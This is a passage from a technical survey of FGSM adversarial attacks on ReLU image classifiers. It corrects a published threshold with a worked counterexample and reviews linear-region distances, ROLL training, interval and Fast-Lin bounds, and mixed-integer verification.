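
Theorem 3.4 of Dou and colleagues extends the result to any number of layers. Under the theorem, the loss does not fall if no pre-activation is zero at x and none changes sign between x and x'.

The proof goes through the layers in order. If the same first-layer neurons are on at x and x', the same diagonal matrix D₁ describes the first ReLU at both inputs. The second layer's pre-activations are therefore W₂D₁W₁ times the input at both, and since they also keep their signs, the second ReLU's matrix D₂ is the same too. Repeating this argument through the last layer shows that one local linear map A gives the scores at both inputs, so the linear result applies to softmax(Ax).

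Dou and colleagues' statement of the theorem also requires the final scores to be non-zero and to keep their signs. The proof doesn't use this requirement, because the network doesn't apply a ReLU to its scores. The requirement would also needlessly exclude many successful attacks.

The same argument covers convolutional layers, since each is a linear map on the flattened image. For such a layer, ‖W‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any one filter, because each row of the flattened matrix contains the weights of one filter, though rows at the image border may contain only some of them. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, so an attack of size ε moves each of its outputs by at most ε times the sum of their absolute values, however large the image is.

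The proof needs only small additions to cover other common components. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, and a sum of two affine maps is affine. Average pooling is linear, and batch normalisation is affine once training has fixed its statistics. Max pooling selects the largest of several values, so the proof has to assume that the same entry is the largest at both x and x'.

### The explicit threshold fails for deep networks

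To use the theorem in advance, one needs a value of ε that is small enough to keep every sign. Dou and colleagues offer

ε < minₖ |uₖ|min / ‖Wₖ‖∞,

where the minimum is over the layers and |uₖ|min is the smallest absolute pre-activation in layer k. For a network with one hidden layer, this is the threshold of Theorem 3.2 with an extra and unnecessary term for the output scores. For deeper networks it is wrong, because it assumes that the input to every layer moves by at most ε. That is true of the first layer. The second layer receives the outputs of the first, and these can move by as much as ε‖W₁‖∞.

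A counterexample needs only two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons, and two classes. Let

W₁ = [[10, 0], [0, 10]], W₂ = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]], W₃ = [[1, 1], [−1, −1]],

with x = (1, 0.9) and class 1 as the true class. The first-layer pre-activations are 10 and 9. The second-layer ones are 1 and −1, and the scores are also 1 and −1. The margin is 2 and the loss is 0.127.

The three ratios in the formula are 9/10 for the first layer and 1/2 for both the second layer and the output layer, so the stated threshold is 0.5. As long as both inputs stay positive, this network's margin is 20|x₁ − x₂|, and FGSM again lowers x₁ and raises x₂.

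| ε | Second-layer pre-activations | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, −1 | 2 | 0.127 |
| 0.04 | 0.2, −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.513 |
| 0.05 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | −1, 1 | 2 | 0.127 |
| 0.4 | −7, 7 | 14 | 0.0000008 |

At ε = 0.4, well within the stated threshold, the step cuts the loss from 0.127 to less than a millionth. The step changes the signs in the second layer, so it doesn't contradict Theorem 3.4. The mistake is the claim that this ε is small enough for the theorem's condition to hold. Every step between 0.1 and 0.5 lowers the loss in the same way.

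The first layer multiplies the input by 10, and the stated threshold is ten times the true stability radius of 0.05. Increasing the multiplier can make this ratio arbitrarily large. If the first layer multiplies by c ≥ 2 and x = (1, 1 − 1/c), the second-layer pre-activations are still 1 and −1 and the stated threshold is still 0.5, but the true radius is 1/(2c).

The formula is safe if the norms of the earlier layers multiply to at most one at every depth, because the signal then can't grow as it passes through them. Ordinary networks don't meet this condition, because the usual initialisation gives weights a typical size of 1/√n. The absolute values in a row of n weights then add up to about √n, which is over 30 for a layer with 1,000 inputs.

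No published correction seems to exist. Bao Wang, one of the three authors, has a publication list at the University of Utah that includes papers up to 2025 and still gives the work only as a November 2018 preprint. Tanner avoids the problem by considering only networks with one hidden layer.

### Two correct thresholds

One repair follows the input's effect on each neuron through all the earlier layers. Let

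Bₖ = WₖDₖ₋₁Wₖ₋₁ ⋯ D₁W₁

be the local linear map from the input to the pre-activations of layer k, with rows bₖⱼ. The exact stability radius of a deep network is

r(x) = minₖ,ⱼ |uₖⱼ| / ‖bₖⱼ‖₁,

where the minimum is over every neuron in every hidden layer. This is the ℓ∞ case of Lemma 3.1 of Croce and colleagues, who prove it for all ℓp norms by finding the distance from x to each of the hyperplanes that bound the linear region.

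The rows bₖⱼ are correct only while the earlier neurons keep their signs, so the proof goes one layer at a time to avoid circular reasoning. The first-layer formula is correct everywhere, so the first-layer signs can't change within the radius. The second-layer formula is then correct throughout the box, so its signs can't change either. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the last hidden layer.

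In the counterexample, the second layer's rows are (10, −10) and (−10, 10), and the absolute values in each row sum to 20. This gives a ratio of 1/20, or 0.05. The first layer's ratios, 1 and 0.9, are larger, so the radius is 0.05. A step of 0.04 is within this radius and raises the loss to 0.513, as the theorem guarantees.

Lee and colleagues describe the same hyperplanes using the gradient of each pre-activation with respect to the input, and derive the corresponding radius for the Euclidean norm. They consider the ℓ∞ box intractable because the number of corners to check grows exponentially with the input dimension. The formula above avoids checking corners, since the most an affine function can change within the box is ε times the ℓ1 norm of its gradient.

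Computing a gradient for every neuron takes the most computation. Lee and colleagues compute all these gradients exactly by running forward passes in parallel, and the number of passes is proportional to the number of input coordinates. An image of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours has 268,203 coordinates, so to train a residual network on images of that size, they estimated the training objective from a random subset of the passes.

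"Exact" here refers to the activation pattern. A neuron may switch without changing the scores, for instance if every neuron it feeds is off and stays off. Lee and colleagues therefore note that the distance to the edge of a linear region is only a lower bound on how far the input can move before the network's gradient changes.

A cheaper repair multiplies the norms of the layers. The ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so an attack of size ε moves the pre-activations of layer k by at most ε‖W₁‖∞‖W₂‖∞⋯‖Wₖ‖∞. All signs are safe if

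ε < minₖ |uₖ|min / (‖W₁‖∞‖W₂‖∞⋯‖Wₖ‖∞),

with k running over the hidden layers. In the counterexample this also gives 0.05, because the second-layer norm is 2 and the first-layer norm is 10. For a residual block, the factor is one plus the product of the norms along the branch that the skip connection bypasses.

The radius computed from the product of layer norms never exceeds the exact radius but can be far below it, because the product assumes that every layer receives the worst possible change from the one before and includes neurons that are off. Suppose a network has layers of width n and random weights of typical size 1/√n. Ignoring constant factors, each layer norm is about √n, so the product over k layers is about n^(k/2). In the local linear map, positive and negative contributions largely cancel, so the absolute values in each row sum to only about √n, whatever the depth. For three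 layers of width 1,000, the radius computed from the product would be roughly 1,000 times smaller than the exact one.

### Steps towards a chosen class

A targeted step needs two limits on ε. The first keeps the neurons' signs unchanged, so the network behaves as a linear classifier. The second prevents overshooting, which can happen even in a linear classifier.

For a network with one hidden layer, Theorem 4.2 of Dou and colleagues guarantees that the target loss doesn't rise if ε is below both |Wx|min/‖W‖∞ and the limit from Theorem 4.1, computed with the local linear map in place of the weight matrix. The theorem still assumes that no pre-activation and no entry of the gradient is zero.

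Theorem 4.3, for deeper networks, keeps these assumptions and the condition on the signs but leaves out the limit on overshooting. As stated, it is false. Take a network whose hidden layers multiply by the identity matrix, so that positive inputs pass through unchanged, and let the scores of the three classes be

x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 3x₁ − x₂.

The second class is the target. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the softmax output, so we can subtract x₁ + x₂ from each. This leaves 0, d and 2d, where d = x₁ − x₂. These are the scores in the previous section's overshooting example.

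At x = (6, 5), d is 1 and the target loss is 1.408. A targeted step of ε = 1.5 moves the input to (4.5, 6.5), where d is −2 and the target loss is 2.143. Every pre-activation and every score is positive at both inputs, and neither entry of the gradient is zero. The step raises the target loss even though all the conditions of Theorem 4.3 hold.

Adding the missing limit on ε makes the theorem correct. In this example, Theorem 4.1's formula gives a limit of 0.14, and the alternative from Hoeffding's lemma gives 0.58, but any ε below 1 would lower the target loss.

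### The ResNet56 experiments

Dou and colleagues present the ResNet56 attack curves from the previous section as numerical confirmation of their theorems. They also varied the number of steps at ε = 0.02, and both the untargeted and targeted attacks became more successful with more steps.

The accuracy curves don't test the sign condition, because nobody recorded which neurons changed sign. The theorem predicts that the loss rises on each image whose activation pattern stays the same after the step. A fall in accuracy is consistent with that, but it's equally consistent with the attack working even though thousands of neurons changed sign.

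Accuracy can also hide the failures that the theorem is meant to exclude. In the |x₁ − x₂| network, a step of ε = 1 more than halves the loss, but the prediction is correct before and after, so the image would not change the accuracy. A test set could contain many such images and its accuracy could still fall steadily because of the others.

The targeted curve uses ten steps per image, and Dou and colleagues clip the result of each step with a parameter α, which they set to 0.1. If the clipping limits the total change to each pixel, as it usually does, ten steps of 0.01 in the same direction reach the limit. The attack size is then 0.1 for most of the curve, and the horizontal axis shows only the length of each step. The decline in success beyond a step size of 0.015 may come from overshooting, from steps too coarse for the fixed limit, or from neurons that switch sign, and the curve alone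 can't separate these causes.

A direct test would run the network on x and x' for every image, compare the two activation patterns and record both losses. The loss can't fall where the patterns match, except through rounding errors, so the test would be most useful for measuring how often they match at a given ε and how the loss changes when they don't. A complete match is a strict requirement for ResNet56, because the standard network has 532,480 ReLU neurons for each CIFAR-10 image, and a single pre-activation close to zero can make the stability radius tiny.

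## How small the linear regions of trained networks are

A standard attack on CIFAR images moves each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 0.031. FGSM is guaranteed to raise the loss with such a step only if no neuron changes sign along the way. Researchers have measured, mostly in small networks, how far images lie from the edge of their linear region, and the distances are far below 0.031.

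### Computing the distance

The stability radius is the absolute value of a neuron's pre-activation divided by the ℓ1 norm of its input gradient, minimized over all hidden neurons. Most published measurements use the gradient's Euclidean norm instead, so they give a Euclidean distance.

The stability radius is never larger than the Euclidean distance, because the ℓ1 norm of a gradient is at least its Euclidean norm. A Euclidean distance below 0.031 therefore proves that a box of size 8/255 does not fit inside the region. A tighter limit is

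r(x) ≤ d₂² / d₁,

where d₂ is the Euclidean distance and d₁ is the furthest that any single pixel can move, with the others fixed, before some neuron might switch. The inequality holds because the squared Euclidean norm of a gradient is at most its ℓ1 norm times its largest absolute entry.

### More neurons, nearer boundaries

Each neuron adds a boundary, so inputs should lie closer to a boundary in a larger network. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that in networks with random weights and biases, the average boundary area per unit volume of input space grows in proportion to the number of neurons, N. The average number of regions along a line through the input space of these networks also grows only in proportion to N, although some specially constructed deep networks have exponentially many regions.

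This result also limits how close the boundaries can be to a typical input. The points within a distance t of some boundary fill a thin layer around it, with a volume roughly proportional to t times the boundary's area. If t is a small enough multiple of 1/N, the layer can't fill the whole input space, and a fixed share of inputs must lie further than t from every boundary. For inputs drawn uniformly from the unit cube, the average Euclidean distance is therefore at least

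c / (B G N),

where c is a constant, B is the peak probability density of the biases and G bounds the average size of the neurons' gradients.

The bound means the distance can't shrink faster than 1/N, but the evidence that it shrinks at all comes from experiments. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST to a test accuracy of 95–98% and measured the distance from 10,000 random points with pixel statistics similar to the dataset's. The average stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, rising quickly at first and then falling more slowly. Real training and test images gave similar results.

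If the pixels run from 0 to 1, even the upper figure of 1.5/N falls below the attack's step size of 8/255 once a network has more than 47 neurons. For ResNet56, which has 532,480 neurons, it would be about 0.000003, or about 11,000 times smaller than the step. This extrapolates from small fully connected networks to a large convolutional one, so the estimate is a rough guide to scale at best.

### What Lee and colleagues measured on MNIST

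Lee and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 300 neurons, which reached 98% accuracy. The median Euclidean distance from a test image to the edge of its linear region was 0.0006. For a network with this total of 1,200 neurons, the range found by Hanin and Rolnick would be 0.0003 to 0.0013. The largest distance among all 10,000 test images was 0.0091, so a box of size 8/255 (about 0.031) did not fit inside the region of any image.

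The median of d₁ was 0.0053, a little over one grey level in 255. So for half the images, changing one suitably chosen pixel by two grey levels switches a neuron, if pixel values are allowed to leave their legal range. Putting the two medians into the inequality above gives a typical stability radius of at most about 0.00007, less than 1/400 of 8/255.

A box that doesn't fit contains some perturbation that switches a neuron, but FGSM tries only one perturbation, which may not switch any. The measured distances allow a rough estimate of how likely that is. Their quartiles of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0013 are close to those of an exponential distribution. This would be expected if the neurons' boundaries lay at random distances from the image, with about 1,150 of them per unit of distance. A step of size ε with random signs moves the image an average of about 0.8ε towards or away from any given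 boundary. With ε = 8/255, about 29 boundaries are within that range, and the step moves towards and crosses about half of them.

By this estimate, a random-sign step of ε = 8/255 switches about 14 of the 1,200 neurons, and the chance that it switches none is negligible. FGSM probably switches more, since its signs aren't random. At ε = 0.25, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST, the random-sign estimate is about 115 neurons. The exact sign condition therefore fails at both sizes, although at 8/255 only about 1% of the neurons violate it.

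### Training for larger regions

Lee and colleagues' training method, ROLL (robust local linearity), is designed to push the boundaries away from the data. They first considered directly maximising the distance to the nearest boundary, but that objective depends on a single neuron at a time and is hard to optimise. ROLL instead penalises every neuron by the squared norm of its gradient plus C·max(0, 1 − |u|), where u is its pre-activation and C is a constant. The penalty is smaller for neurons whose pre-activations are far from zero and change slowly with the input.

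| Training on MNIST | Accuracy | Median Euclidean distance | Largest Euclidean distance | Upper limit on the typical stability radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0091 | 0.00007 |
| ROLL, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.107 | 0.0016 |
| ROLL, C = 1 | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.435 | 0.0055 |

The last column is an estimate from the medians of d₁ and d₂. ROLL made the median distance about 50 times larger and lowered accuracy by one percentage point, but an attack of 8/255 is still more than five times the typical stability radius. With ordinary training, every test image was in a different region. In the 97% model, the 10,000 images fell into 8,523 regions, some of which contained similar-looking digits such as 1s and 7s.

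Croce and colleagues designed a penalty that also uses the decision boundary. It applies to a training image if the network misclassifies it, or if the edge of its linear region or the decision boundary is closer than a chosen distance. To speed up training, they applied the penalty to many of the nearest neuron boundaries at once, starting with 10% of the hidden neurons and ending with 2%.

The method worked best on German traffic signs. In a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, the share of test images provably closer to the decision boundary than to the edge of their linear region, in Euclidean distance, rose from 1.12% to 99.97%. A step can change the prediction without leaving the region only for such images. Test error fell slightly, from 12.27% to 11.15%. In the same type of network, the share rose from 0.37% to 11.22% on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and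 from 0.02% to 0.20% on MNIST. In convolutional networks, the share never exceeded 0.09% on the three datasets.

Training against ℓ∞ attacks, the kind FGSM makes, reduced accuracy more. Test error rose from 24.63% to 34.61% for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and from 9.49% to 18.11% for a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST. The CIFAR-10 network was also meant to resist attacks of only 2/255. Croce and colleagues found that the best target distance was usually 1.5 to 2 times the attack size, or 3/255 to 4/255 here. The penalty is zero beyond the target, so it does not favor regions that extend to 8/255.

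### Longer training and larger networks

More recent work often measures local complexity, the density of linear regions around the data, which is high when many region boundaries are close to the data. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) connects low local complexity with robustness and low-dimensional internal representations. It leaves a detailed account of how local complexity changes during training as an open problem.

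The distances may grow if training continues long enough. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) cites a finding by Humayun and colleagues that regions migrate late in training, away from the data points and towards the decision boundary. Hanin and Rolnick followed their networks for 20 epochs and may have stopped before this happened. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also uses distances to the neurons' boundaries to analyse the same migration in networks with skip connections.

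Exact distances in pixel units appear to be scarce for large networks, partly because they take so much computation. Lee and colleagues judged it impractical to compute them for their 18-layer residual network without a cluster of GPUs. They instead measured how much that network's gradient changes within the attack box, which is closer to what an attacker needs to know.

### Near-linearity beyond one region

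FGSM can still be certain to raise the loss after many neurons have switched, provided the gradient doesn't change too much. Take a network with two classes, and let a be the gradient at x of the wrong class's score minus the true class's score. Suppose this gradient never differs from a by more than D, in the ℓ1 norm, at any point along the step. The logit margin then falls by at least

ε(‖a‖₁ − D),

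because each unit of the step lowers the margin by ‖a‖₁, give or take at most D. The loss must therefore rise if D is less than ‖a‖₁, however many regions the step crosses. In the |x₁ − x₂| network the gradient reverses at the edge of the region, so D is twice ‖a‖₁ and the guarantee ends there.

The earlier estimate of 14 switched neurons suggests the MNIST network may satisfy this weaker condition at 8/255. Suppose half the neurons are on, the switches are spread evenly over the four layers, and switched neurons affect the gradient as much as randomly chosen active ones. The gradient would then change by about 30% of its size. At ε = 0.25 the same calculation gives almost 90%, which would barely satisfy the condition. FGSM's direction isn't random, so the true changes could be larger.

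Lee and colleagues trained the residual network on Caltech-256, a dataset of 256 object categories, and directly measured how much the gradient of the true class's score changes within a box of size 8/256 around an image. They searched for the point of largest change with a genetic algorithm, since the second derivatives of a piecewise linear network are zero wherever they exist. With ordinary training, the median of the largest change found was 1,118 in the ℓ1 norm, and the median of the average change at random points was 777. They don't give the size of the original gradient, so one can't tell whether 1,118 is a small change or a complete reversal. ROLL reduced both medians by only about 6%, with almost the same accuracy.

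Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much the gradient changes over a step, relative to the original gradient. They call the typical distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example the mesoscopic scale, and propose that networks are almost linear at that scale. They tested one classifier on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 and another on ImageNet at 4/255, dividing each step into 100 parts and comparing the gradients along the way. The gradient barely changed when the step was in a random direction. It changed more when the step followed the gradient, because small deviations accumulated. The average change was nearly the same for both classifiers, although ImageNet inputs have almost 50 times as many dimensions.

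These results are weak evidence about ordinary ReLU networks. Both classifiers came from RobustBench, a public benchmark of models built to resist attacks, and training a network to resist attacks can make it more linear. The ImageNet classifier was also a Swin transformer, which normally uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU and so has no exact linear regions.

Their attack, MALT, provides indirect evidence. For each wrong class, it divides the gap in scores by the norm of the difference between the two classes' gradients, which would give the distance to the decision boundary if the network were linear. It then runs a 100-step attack on each of the nine classes with the smallest results. On the Swin transformer, MALT reduced accuracy under attack to 59.84%, compared with 59.90% for AutoAttack, and took about a fifth of the time. The gradients at the original image therefore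 help to predict which classes an attack can reach. But a ranking can be useful even if the gradients change considerably, and the attack recomputes them at every step, so its success doesn't show that a single step would raise the loss.

Melamed and colleagues also prove a form of near-linearity for trained networks with one hidden layer, assuming that all the training data lie in a low-dimensional subspace and that training changes only the first layer. Gradient descent then adds only combinations of training inputs to each neuron's weights, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial values. The trained network is therefore nearly linear in those perpendicular directions, as a random network is.

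The proof does not cover the ReLU, because it requires an activation whose slope changes smoothly and never falls below some positive β. Its bound is also too weak to be useful for small images. With 3,072 inputs, 1,000 neurons and a failure probability of 1%, the bound allows an attack of 8/255 to change the gradient by up to about 2.3L, where L is the fastest rate at which the activation's slope can change. The theorem guarantees only that the gradient before the attack is at least about 0.96β, so the bound rules out a complete reversal only for activations whose slope changes very slowly.

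## Limits on the loss from bounds on pre-activations

The theorems so far guarantee that an FGSM step raises the loss by at least a certain amount, but a defender wants to know the most the loss can rise. A limit that holds for the whole attack box applies to the FGSM step and every other perturbation of the same size, and it can hold even if the box spans many linear regions.

The calculation needs a lower and an upper bound on every pre-activation, valid for all inputs in the box. If a neuron's lower bound is positive, the neuron is on throughout the box and its ReLU has no effect. If its upper bound is negative, the neuron is off throughout the box, and deleting it changes no score there. A neuron of either kind is called stable. If zero lies between the bounds, the neuron is undecided. It may switch somewhere in the box, or the bounds may be too wide to prove that it doesn't.

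A stable neuron's output is an affine function of the previous layer, so only undecided neurons can make the scores non-affine inside the box. If no neurons are undecided, the whole box lies in one linear region and the earlier guarantee applies.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), replaces every number in the network by an interval. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give each interval a centre and a radius. At the input, the centres are the coordinates of x and every radius is ε. If the inputs to layer k have centres c and radii r, its pre-activations have

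centres Wₖc + bₖ and radii |Wₖ|r,

where |Wₖ| holds the absolute values of the weights. The bounds are the centre minus the radius and the centre plus the radius. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both bounds gives the interval for the neuron's output, and the next layer repeats the calculation. The whole procedure costs about as much as running the network twice.

First-layer bounds are exact because each input coordinate can move independently. In deeper layers, the intervals are at least as tight as the limits obtained by multiplying layer norms, since the ReLU never moves either end of an interval further from the neuron's value at x. The intervals can still be much too wide because the method does not account for neurons in the same layer depending on the same inputs.

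*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one input z between 0 and 1. Two hidden neurons compute z + 2 and −z + 2, and the output is their sum. Both neurons are always on, so the output is always 4. Interval bounds put the first neuron between 2 and 3 and the second between 1 and 2, so they put the output between 3 and 5. The bounds are loose even though the network is linear over the whole input range.

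### Fast-Lin: two parallel lines

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, avoid this problem by expressing each bound as an affine function of the input. Their method, Fast-Lin, leaves always-on neurons as they are and deletes the ones that are always off. For an undecided neuron whose pre-activation u lies between −s and t, with s and t positive, it uses

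ku ≤ max(0, u) ≤ k(u + s),  k = t/(s + t).

These are two parallel lines. The upper one meets the graph of the ReLU at both ends of the range, and the lower one passes through the origin. The vertical distance between them is st/(s + t), which is smaller than both s and t, so a neuron whose range extends only slightly past zero on one side loosens the bounds very little.

To bound a score from below, Fast-Lin replaces each undecided neuron with its lower line if its outgoing weight is positive, and with its upper line if that weight is negative. This gives a lower bound that is affine in the previous layer. Repeating the substitution back to the input gives an affine function of x, whose minimum over the box is its value at the centre minus ε times the ℓ1 norm of its coefficients. The upper bound swaps the two lines and takes the maximum instead. Because the lines are parallel, the two affine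 functions have the same coefficients and differ only in their constants.

The lines depend on s and t, so the method must work forwards through the network. It computes the first layer's bounds exactly, uses them to draw that layer's lines, uses those lines to bound the second layer's pre-activations, and so on. In Xiao and colleagues' example, the contributions of z cancel, and Fast-Lin gives exactly 4.

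Weng and colleagues measured how loose their bounds were by finding the largest ε at which the bounds still ruled out a change to a randomly chosen wrong class. In a two-layer MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer, this ε averaged 0.031 over 100 images, while the exact distance to the nearest such adversarial example averaged 0.078. In a three-layer network of the same width, the averages were 0.023 and 0.068. Nobody could compute the exact distance for three layers of 1,024 neurons, but Fast-Lin certified an ε of 0.022, about 300 times the 0.00007 certified by multiplying layer norms.

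### From the margin to the loss

Suppose that throughout the box, mⱼ, the true class's lead over class j, is at least Mⱼ. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ)), where the sum runs over the wrong classes. It can only grow when some mⱼ falls, so everywhere in the box

L ≤ log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−Mⱼ)).

If every Mⱼ is positive, the prediction is also correct everywhere in the box.

It is better to bound the difference mⱼ directly than to bound the two scores separately and subtract. For example, if the true class scores h and the other class scores h − 1, where h is a neuron's output between 0 and 1, the margin is always 1, but separate bounds guarantee only that it is at least 0. Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the subtraction into the last layer's weights. Even with exact values of Mⱼ, the limit on the loss can be too high when there are more than two classes, because the perturbation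 that most raises one wrong class's score relative to the true class's may not raise another's.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) explains that the worst loss in the box is at least the loss that any attack reaches and at most the loss computed from the bounds. An FGSM step gives a lower limit with little computation, and the gap between the two limits is the remaining uncertainty about the worst loss.

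In the earlier network whose margin is |x₁ − x₂|, the two hidden pre-activations are x₁ − x₂ and its negative. At x = (0.5, 0) with ε = 0.1, the first pre-activation stays between 0.3 and 0.7, so the first unit is always on and the second is always off. The margin is therefore at least 0.3 and the loss at most 0.554. The FGSM step reaches both values, so these bounds are tight.

At ε = 0.4 the first pre-activation lies between −0.3 and 1.3 and the second between −1.3 and 0.3, so each neuron can be on or off. Interval bounds put their outputs between 0 and 1.3 and between 0 and 0.3. Adding these ranges gives 0 to 1.6, as if both neurons could be on at once. Fast-Lin bounds each output with two parallel lines, of slope 0.8125 for the first neuron and 0.1875 for the second. The lower lines add up to 0.625(x₁ − x₂), which can fall to −0.1875, and the upper lines add up to 0.625(x₁ − x₂) + 0.4875,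 which can reach 1.3.

| Method, ε = 0.4 | Lowest margin | Highest margin | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | 0 | 1.3 | 0.693 |
| Interval bounds | 0 | 1.6 | 0.693 |
| Fast-Lin | −0.1875 | 1.3 | 0.791 |

The FGSM step ends at a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.554, well short of the worst case. Interval bounds give the exact maximum loss here. Fast-Lin doesn't, because its lower lines go below zero, which a ReLU's output can't do. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 would be a valid lower line, and a slope of 0 for both neurons gives the correct minimum of 0. A user can also compute both sets of bounds and keep the tighter lower bound and the tighter upper bound.

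Bounds on pre-activations can also prove that FGSM raises the loss even after some neurons have switched. The previous section showed that the loss must rise if the gradient of the score difference changes by less than its ℓ1 norm along the step. With one hidden layer and two classes, this change is at most the sum of |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖₁ over the undecided neurons, where wⱼ is the vector of neuron j's incoming weights and vⱼ is the difference between its two outgoing weights. In the example at ε = 0.4, this sum is 4 and the gradient's norm is 2, so the test can't guarantee that the loss rises. Weng and colleagues' second algorithm, Fast-Lip, bounds gradients over the box in a similar way, but uses these bounds to bound the effect of an attack.

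### Exact answers from mixed-integer programming

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, remove the slack altogether. Each undecided neuron gets a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, and its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ u, y ≤ ta, y ≤ u + s(1 − a).

The first and third conditions force y to be 0 when a = 0, and the second and fourth force y to equal u when a = 1. All the conditions are linear, so a standard solver can search for an input in the box that the network misclassifies, or prove that none exists.

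In the worst case, the solver has to try both values of a for every undecided neuron, so each such neuron doubles the number of combinations. Weng and colleagues cite proofs that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest adversarial perturbation in the ℓ1 norm to within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons.

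Stable neurons need no such variable, so Tjeng and colleagues put much of their effort into proving neurons stable before the search starts. They compute interval bounds first and use slower linear programming only for neurons that are still undecided. They also drop any wrong class whose score can't be the highest in the box. Their solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images for a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs, trained on CIFAR-10 to resist attacks of 8/255.

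### How many neurons are stable

All the networks in this comparison had robust training. In two of the three methods, the training loss included an upper bound on the worst-case loss, derived from either a linear or a semidefinite program. The linear version is due to Wong and Kolter, whose layer bounds are the same as Fast-Lin's. The third method trained on PGD attacks. The table gives averages per MNIST test image for a box of size 0.1.

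| Training method | Network | Hidden neurons | Undecided neurons | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-program bound | large convolutional | 48,064 | 312 (0.6%) | 46 s |
| Linear-program bound | small convolutional | 4,804 | 121 (2.5%) | 3.5 s |
| PGD attacks | small convolutional | 4,804 | 546 (11.4%) | 136 s |
| PGD attacks | fully connected | 400 | 55 (13.8%) | 3.7 s |
| Semidefinite bound | fully connected | 500 | 298 (59.5%) | 312 s |

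The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but PGD training left 4.5 times as many neurons undecided and made verification almost 40 times slower. Total size matters much less, since the largest network took a third as long to verify as the PGD-trained one.

Even 121 undecided neurons are too many for the exact sign condition, so Theorem 3.4 can't guarantee that the loss rises for a typical image at ε = 0.1. Near-linearity is far more plausible with 2.5% of the neurons undecided, but the count doesn't show how much those neurons contribute to the gradient.

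Tjeng and colleagues also verified small convolutional networks that used the linear-program bound with larger values of ε. Each row of the next table uses the same ε for training and testing.

| ε | Error, no attack | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Always on | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 32% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 67% | 2.4% |
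| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 83% | 3.1% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 91% | 3.6% |

The share of undecided neurons hardly changes, but the share that are always on nearly triples. For an average image, 91% of the last network's ReLUs are always on, so the network is close to a linear classifier. This may help explain why it misclassifies a quarter of unaltered digits. PGD missed few adversarial examples at ε = 0.1 but about a fifth of them at 0.4, so an attack's success rate can be a poor estimate of the true worst case.

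Stability can also end abruptly just above the attack size used in training. In the small convolutional network trained with the linear-program bound at ε = 0.1, the number of undecided neurons rose sharply once the box size exceeded 0.102. This is probably because the training loss depends only on bounds for a box of size 0.1, so it does not reward stability in a larger one.

That explanation may be incomplete, because Tjeng and colleagues saw no such jump in the network trained with the semidefinite bound, which was also trained against attacks of size 0.1. But over half of that network's neurons were already undecided at 0.1. The fully connected network trained on PGD attacks showed no jump either, but its training attacks had size 0.15, so there was less reason to expect one near 0.1.

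### Training for stability

Tjeng and colleagues suggested adding a term to the training loss that rewards stable neurons, and Xiao and colleagues built one. For each neuron with lower bound l and upper bound t, they add a multiple of

−tanh(1 + lt).

The product lt of the two bounds is positive when the neuron is stable and negative when it is undecided, so training pushes the bounds towards the same sign. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, improved where possible by cancelling terms that pass through always-on neurons. In the third layer of the MNIST networks, plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of undecided neurons by 128.5%, and the improved version overestimated it by less than 36.8%.

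On MNIST with ε = 0.1, a strong version of the penalty reduced the number of undecided neurons by 84% and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Milder versions made verification 4 to 13 times faster and lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalty raised the share of test images that the solver could prove safe within two minutes each from 7.09% to 20.27%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 50.69% to 40.45%, and accuracy under PGD fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to faster proofs, and the PGD results are no evidence that the penalty made the network more robust.

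Gowal and colleagues train on an average of the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss, which they compute from the interval bounds using the formula above. They raise ε slowly from zero because training is unstable otherwise. Interval bounds are very loose for most networks, but this training adjusts the weights until the bounds become tight. In 2018 the method certified 32.04% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, compared with 21.78% for the best earlier result they cite.

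### Certified accuracy in 2026

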